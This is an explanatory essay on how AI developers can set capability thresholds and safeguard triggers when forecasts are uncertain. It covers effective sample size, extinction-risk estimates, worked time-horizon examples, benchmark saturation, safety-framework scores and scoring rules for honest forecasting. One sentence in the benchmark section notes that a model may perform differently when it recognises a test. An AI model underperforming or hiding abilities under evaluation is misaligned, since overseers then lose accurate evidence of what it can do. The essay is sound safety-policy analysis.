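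Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If every pair of forecast errors has correlation ρ, then n forecasts carry as much information about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, the 40 estimates that ten companies might publish under the EU's Code would be worth about three. A thousand would also be worth about three, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. Asking more questions about the same year therefore adds little. In Höltgen's bound, it took about 200 independent cases to be fairly sure of noticing an average error of 0.2, and AI forecasting will not have those for a very long time.

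These forecasters therefore cannot be shown to be well calibrated, but large miscalibration can still be detected. If an event happens after a forecaster called it nearly impossible, that is strong evidence that she is miscalibrated, even if there are few other cases.

Forecasts can also be checked before the final outcome is known. If a forecast already includes everything the forecaster expects to learn, the direction of her next revision should be unpredictable. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 (published in 2018) to 2047 (from 2023), and Cotra's median moved from the 2050s to 2040 between 2020 and 2022. A long run of revisions in one direction is a warning, as with the cod assessments that were repeatedly revised down. But one big surprise would also move everyone's forecasts in the same direction at once. *Artificial General Intelligence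 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers learned something or kept to an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

### Probabilities of extinction

Some of the most quoted numbers in AI policy are estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put that chance above 10% within a decade. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such figures.

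Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction by AI to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to use in this way. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The remaining option is personal judgement, which may produce only a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that imposes burdens on people, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject, and that an unexplained probability does not meet this standard.

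They think numerical forecasts are usually good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They also don't object to companies using extinction estimates privately.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a good short-term record doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

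One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the probability by refusing to state it. Under the cost-loss rule, a government that declines to pay for a precaution acts as though the probability were below C/L. Stating the probability at least lets others argue with it. This answers the objection to using numbers, but it doesn't make any particular number reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late to act on it.

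Another approach is to forecast smaller disasters as well, because people can check those forecasts sooner. The columnist Tim Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered forecasting contests, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People will eventually be able to compare the small-loss forecasts with events, and the results may help them judge the large-loss forecasts, provided that both kinds of loss have similar causes.

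The biologists' estimates of catastrophe are harder to check than forecasts of benchmark scores but easier to check than forecasts of extinction. The chance of fifty years without a catastrophe would be 86% if the true risk were 0.3% a year and 47% if it were 1.5%. Fifty safe years would therefore do little to show which figure was right, yet a developer that sets a threshold on virology skills needs to know how much the risk rises when a model crosses it.

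## How should an AI threshold be set when the forecast is uncertain?

An AI developer has to decide when to start building safeguards long before anyone can tell whether its forecasts are calibrated. But it can work out which forecast errors would change that decision and allow a margin for them.

Suppose a company's best model has a time horizon of 3 hours. The company believes that a model with a 20-hour horizon would be dangerous without better safeguards, which would take nine months to build. Going from 3 hours to 20 takes 2.74 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.3 months or faster, it will reach 20 hours before the safeguards are ready, even if the company starts building them today.

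The company's forecasters expect a doubling time of 5 months, which would put the 20-hour model almost 14 months away. They describe their uncertainty with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 5 months and a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the doubling time is below 3.3 months then depends on

z = ln(3.29 / 5) / 0.3 = −1.40

A bell curve has about 8% of its area below −1.40, so the safeguards have an 8% chance of being late.

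Starting early costs money and takes staff away from other work, but being late could be far worse. Suppose the company decides to start as soon as the chance of being late reaches 5%. The chance is 8%, so it should start now. If the forecasters had been overconfident and set the standard deviation at 0.2, they would have put the chance at 2% and the company would have waited, even though the median forecast would still have been 5 months.

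### Errors that change the decision

| Standard deviation | Doubling times that the forecasters give a two-thirds chance | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 to 5.5 months | below 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 4.1 to 6.1 months | 2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 to 6.7 months | 8% |
| 0.4 | 3.4 to 7.5 months | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 to 8.2 months | 20% |

A company could easily choose too small a standard deviation. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.1. But METR's estimates for the trends since 2024 (89 days) and since 2019 (about 196 days) both lie outside that interval. The interval covers the error in fitting one trend but not the uncertainty about which trend will continue.

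The median and the lead time matter as much. The next table keeps the standard deviation at 0.3.

| Median doubling time | Safeguards take 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | below 0.1% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 5 months | 0.3% | 8% | 33% |
| 4 months | 2% | 26% | 62% |
| 3 months | 15% | 62% | 90% |

If the company could cut the work from nine months to six, its chance of being late would fall from 8% to 0.3%. It might therefore gain more by preparing part of the safeguards in advance than by improving the forecast.

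Compromising between two trends can also understate the risk. *METR Time Horizons* describes one future in which the horizon keeps doubling every 3.5 months and another in which it returns to doubling every 7 months. A forecaster who thinks these equally likely should report a 21% chance of being late, the average of 42% on the fast trend and 0.6% on the slow one. Assuming a single doubling time of 5 months would give only 8%.

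The danger level is a judgement too. If the true level is 10 hours instead of 20, the chance of being late is 55%, and if it is 40 hours, the chance is 0.7%. Either error would matter more than any likely error in the forecast trend. The level could well be too low, because models complete much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A company that believes this should set a higher danger level on the benchmark and be able to defend the figure.

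The company's 3-hour measurement is uncertain. On METR's revised tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. If the company's measurement is about as uncertain, its model's true horizon could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6 hours. Allowing for this raises the chance of being late from 8% to about 14%. It also raises the confident forecasters' estimate from 2% to about 8%, so even they should tell the company to start.

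### A trigger that outsiders can check

The company can turn its 5% rule into a threshold for the measured horizon. A forecast with a median doubling time of 5 months and a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural log units gives a 5% chance that the doubling time is below 3.05 months. At that pace the horizon doubles 2.95 times in nine months, which multiplies it by 7.7. The company should therefore start when it measures a horizon of 20 / 7.7, or 2.6 hours.

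If the forecasters were certain of 5 months, the trigger would be 5.7 hours. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would be 3.5 hours. The gap between 5.7 and 2.6 hours is the safety margin for errors in the forecast. As in the fisheries, the margin grows with the typical size of the errors. An allowance for measurement error would lower the trigger further.

At 3 hours, the company has already passed its trigger, so even if it starts today, its chance of being late is 8% rather than 5%. It could bring the chance below 4% by finishing in eight months, or it could slow the training of its next model.

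A trigger based on the probability itself would adjust whenever the forecast changed. But forecasters could keep the probability just below the trigger, at 4.9%, and the record of banks and governments gives reason to expect that some would try. An outsider with access to the model can check whether it has reached the 2.6-hour level. It is probably best to calculate that level from the probability, publish both, and recalculate on fixed dates.

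Similarly, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, has the developer publish its best estimate of what a dangerous model would score and a lower early-warning score, below which it is confident that a model isn't dangerous. Before each larger training run, the developer must also write a safety case arguing that the new model will stay below the dangerous level unless the protections are in place, and an outside body must approve the case.

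### How often to test

Like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the trigger has to allow for growth between tests, in addition to the nine months of work.

| Time between tests | How far ahead the trigger must look | Horizon at which to start |
|---|---|---|
| continuous testing | 9 months | 2 h 35 min |
| 1 month | 10 months | 2 h 4 min |
| 3 months | 12 months | 1 h 19 min |
| 6 months | 15 months | 40 min |

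METR's template calls for a full evaluation every six months, and whenever a model has used four times the effective compute of the last one tested. In this example, a company that tested only every six months would have to start at 40 minutes, long before its models seemed remotely dangerous. Frequent testing takes staff time, but it lets the company put off a much larger expense. A company can also run tests that take little staff time every month and save the full evaluation for models that get close to the trigger.

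### When the tests run out

Suppose the company's test can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The test is good enough for a trigger at 2.6 hours, but it can't show later whether a model is safely below 20. At the expected pace, horizons would grow from 16 to 20 hours in only about seven weeks. If the company has put off its safeguards until then, it will have little time to add them and no reliable way to measure how close its models are to 20 hours.

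A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, says in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) that the field is running out of benchmarks that can set an upper limit on AI capabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of METR's tasks, so the upper limit on its time horizon was above 60 hours, although the estimate was 12. The post considers four possible solutions, all with drawbacks.

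- Evaluators could write harder tasks. Paying two experts to complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could cost more than a million dollars, and models might master the tasks before they were ready.
- They could run experiments on how much AI helps people with real work, but those take months.
- They could survey experts. Outside experts may be poorly informed, and the public may distrust a developer's survey of its own staff. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its researchers to conclude that Opus 4.6 was below one of its thresholds.
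- Independent assessors could inspect the company's internal evidence, but the public would then have to trust the assessors.

The post predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities. A model may also perform differently when it recognises a test, so a low score doesn't always show that the model lacks those abilities.

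The important design choice is what a developer must do while the evidence is uncertain. METR's template requires a developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability, with a margin, to put the protections in place or halt development until it has them. If the danger level were 20 hours, this rule would have required the protections for Opus 4.6, even though the model's best estimate was 12 hours. A rule that required protections only after proof that a model is dangerous would reduce a company's obligations as its tests got worse.

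A developer may reasonably object that a rule like this can stop a harmless model because nobody has written a good test. The developer can avoid this by starting to write the next test before models reach the limit of what the current one can measure. In the example, the company needs a test that works up to perhaps 40 hours, and if writing it takes six months, the plan must also include that time.

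### After a missed forecast

Building safeguards doesn't slow the growth of the model's abilities, so the company can score its forecast as easily as a relief agency can score a flood forecast. It doesn't need to wait nine months, because the forecast's median of 5 months and standard deviation of 0.3 imply a schedule.

| Months from now | 5% chance of being below | Median | 5% chance of being above |
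|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 h 52 min | 4 h 33 min | 5 h 56 min |
| 6 | 4 h 59 min | 6 h 54 min | 11 h 43 min |
| 9 | 6 h 26 min | 10 h 27 min | 23 h 9 min |

If the company measures 5 hours 30 minutes after three months, the forecast was a little low, as about one forecast in ten should be, and the company has no reason to change its method. If it measures 8 hours, it has a result that the forecasters gave about a 1 in 500 chance. The cause could be a measurement error, since errors of that size aren't rare. The company should test again with new tasks and act on the 8-hour figure until it has the new results.

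To adjust the margin, the company can divide each past miss by the standard deviation forecast at the time. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the root mean square of the results is about 1. If it is 1.6 instead, the company should raise its standard deviation by that factor, from 0.3 to 0.48. This about doubles the ratio between the danger level and the trigger, from 7.7 to 15.6. For a later danger level of 200 hours, the trigger would be 13 hours instead of 26.

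If the misses all go the same way, the median is probably wrong too, and widening the margin alone would leave the forecast too slow. A few correlated misses can't show how large the correction should be. But widening the margin only makes the company start earlier, while narrowing it too soon could make the safeguards late. So a company should widen the margin after one large surprise but wait for a longer run of good forecasts before narrowing it. It should write this rule down before it knows the results.

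### Thresholds that every company could share

The company in the example chose its own danger level, test and tolerance for being late, as real companies do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

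All twelve companies scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can derive a trigger as the example does, or tell whether a margin is large enough. The scores measure companies' promises rather than their practices, and the criteria came partly from SaferAI itself. A company might manage its risks well without writing much down, though outsiders would struggle to tell.

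*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares several kinds of threshold. A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It is easy to measure, but it misses small models with dangerous abilities and includes large harmless ones, so the Forum recommends it only as a first filter. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm. Aviation regulators can set one because they have long records of failures per flight hour, but AI has no such record. Most companies use capability thresholds. Capability is easier to measure than risk and more directly related to danger than compute, but these thresholds leave out how people will use the model. Outcome thresholds apply when a model could uniquely enable one of a set of described disasters.

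*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper, compares rules for slowing down a leading developer. One, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would set a risk threshold for a whole company. Outside assessors would enforce a maximum existential risk, for example 1% per company per month. That adds up to 11% a year for one company and, if the risks are independent, 45% for five. Assessors would also struggle to tell 1% from 2%. Other rules set minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which assessors could simply count. The time available for slowing down is also limited. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of the next one, which is less than the nine months the safeguards take in the example.

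*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum threshold for all companies, measured in the same way, though any company could adopt a stricter one. For misuse, it starts from expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm becomes $60 million, so AI adds $40 million. A further multiplier depends on the form of release. It is 1 for public access, lower for vetted customers, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download.

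Using inputs they describe as illustrative assumptions, Anterola and colleagues estimate about $68 billion a year of added cybercrime harm from public access to the most advanced models. They compare this with $1 billion, a threshold taken from American state laws that define a catastrophe. The comparison is very sensitive to that choice. They put existing cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, so a model would cross the threshold by increasing it by 0.2%. The laws also refer to damage from a single incident, whereas most of the $68 billion comes from many small frauds, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. Their total leaves out AI's help to defenders.

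When the forecast is uncertain, one proposal is to use a simpler trigger: any complete success on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, within a fixed budget. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards for its model, but Anthropic's had no threshold for hacking. A shared trigger would have applied to both models. The test would need more than ten attempts, though, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to 0.5%.

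An attempt to set a threshold for biological weapons failed because sophisticated attacks have been so rare that every number in the risk model would have been an expert's guess, with no way to test it. The available trials also show why a threshold needs a margin. Anthropic measured how much its models improved experts' scores on a planning exercise, with a warning level of 2 times. Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the true value for Opus 4.5 could be above or below 2.

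For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on the observed rate of progress instead of expected harm. OpenAI's threshold is roughly five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's is twice the earlier rate for a year. The two agree if "several months" means three, because a company would gain an extra year of progress either way, making 15 months of progress in three or 24 months in 12. Anterola and colleagues propose the five-times version as the common minimum, and they used Anthropic's index of test scores to work out whether Mythos Preview had crossed it.

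| | Rise in score | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 |

The ratio is 2.7, so it had not. However, the two thresholds are equal only over those particular periods. A company that progressed at four times the old rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the common minimum. METR's November estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times, is close to Anthropic's own threshold but far below five. The rule also measures past progress, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so it gives no lead time. A company can also lower its rate by holding a model back. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the ratio would have been 1.8.

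Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, suggests gaining lead time for safeguards by testing for precursors, the component abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Standards bodies would list the precursors, and every company would test for them. A shared list would help meet a British government recommendation, cited by Pistillo, that observers with the same information should agree on whether a threshold has been met. But a precursor is useful only if the dangerous ability takes longer to follow it than the safeguards take to put in place, and estimating how long the ability will take requires another forecast.

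### Paying for an honest forecast

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts when the outcome will be observed whatever the forecast is, but a release gate breaks that condition. Suppose a company will release a model only if a forecaster puts the chance of a serious incident below 5%, and pays her £1,000 × (1 − squared error) once it knows whether an incident happened. She believes the chance is 8%. If she says so, the company blocks the model, never observes an outcome and pays her nothing. If she says 4%, the company releases the model and she can expect about £925.

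If the company paid the forecaster £1,000 whenever it blocked a model, she would try to get every model blocked. A fee of £952.50 works because it equals what she would expect to earn from an honest forecast of exactly 5%. If her estimate is below 5%, she expects to earn more by forecasting honestly and having the model released. If it is above 5%, she expects to earn more from the fee. But she gets the same fee for announcing 8% or 80%, so the company learns only whether her estimate is above or below 5%. The scheme also assumes that she cares only about the payment.

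The problem is harder when the company has to compare several options. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. Earlier forecasters have put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. A new expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company rewards each expert for improving on the previous forecast of the option it chooses. If the new expert is honest, the company chooses wind and he earns nothing, because he hasn't improved the wind forecast. If he claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, the worse option, and he earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

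Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the options alike can guarantee honest forecasts. Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every option only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. A company would then sometimes have to release models that its forecasters thought dangerous, which the gate is meant to prevent.

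Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. An ordinary score rewards predictability, so the expert would rather recommend a certain failure than a promising option with an uncertain result. They prove that a payment that keeps the recommendation honest can reward accuracy only about the recommended action's expected value to the decision-maker. Every suitable payment amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. If the decision-maker sells successive shares at rising prices, the number the expert buys reveals how much he thinks the action is worth. Nobody may bet against the action, because that would reward bad advice.

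For AI, the difficulty is that shares in the developer pay more if a release is profitable, even when other people suffer the harm from an incident. To follow the public's interest, the payment would have to fall when outsiders were harmed, and no payment could reflect a catastrophe large enough to end the market.

Other schemes avoid the random choice. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the decision-maker scores forecasts against her private information instead of the outcome. A regulator could ask forecasters to predict the result of an expensive test, run the test afterwards, and pay them whether or not the company released the model, though the value of their forecasts would depend on the quality of the test. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more forecasters compete so that one gains what the others lose, and the decision-maker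 considers only the most favourable forecast for each option. A forecaster who makes a bad option look good may get it chosen, but then loses to a more accurate rival. This scheme would fail if the rivals agreed to share their winnings.

Many of the people who know most about a model work for its developer and have a stake in whether it is released. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating such experts for whatever they lose from the decision, so that they have no reason to steer it. An employee whose shares would fall by £100,000 if the release were delayed would have to be paid £100,000, and the company would have to know that figure. Asking someone without shares would often be cheaper.

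### Who should make the forecast

Outside forecasters have no stake in the decision, but they know only what the developer shows them about its unreleased models. Under METR's template, the developer shares its estimates with an auditor every three to six months, so the auditor can compare them with later results. The auditor's independence also depends on who pays it and who can end its contract.

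Outsiders need to trust a company less when it publishes forecasts with fixed scoring dates. The company in the example could publish its schedule for three, six and nine months, name the version of the test, and let anyone score it. The forecasts could still draw on insiders' knowledge, but they would be on record. A company could still forecast slow growth to appear far from danger, but the three-month results would quickly expose this. The schedule can't show whether the danger level is right. If the company pauses training, its later forecasts can't be scored, so it should also publish a forecast for continued training.

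If the team that forecasts the horizon is separate from the decision-makers, and doesn't know or control what the company will do at 5%, it also has less reason to choose 0.2 over 0.3. Few developers have such a structure. Stelling and colleagues gave the median developer 0% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and gave seven of the twelve 0% for involving internal auditors. Separation didn't stop British ministers from adjusting their plans until the official forecast fitted the rule, and a developer could likewise change its release dates or its tests.

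These arrangements guard against different faults, so a company can combine them. Its board can set the 5% tolerance and the danger level, a separate team can publish the dated forecast, and an outside assessor with access to the unreleased models can repeat the measurement. The board needs to decide first, because if it has already seen the 8% forecast, it can convince itself that it always meant to tolerate 10%.
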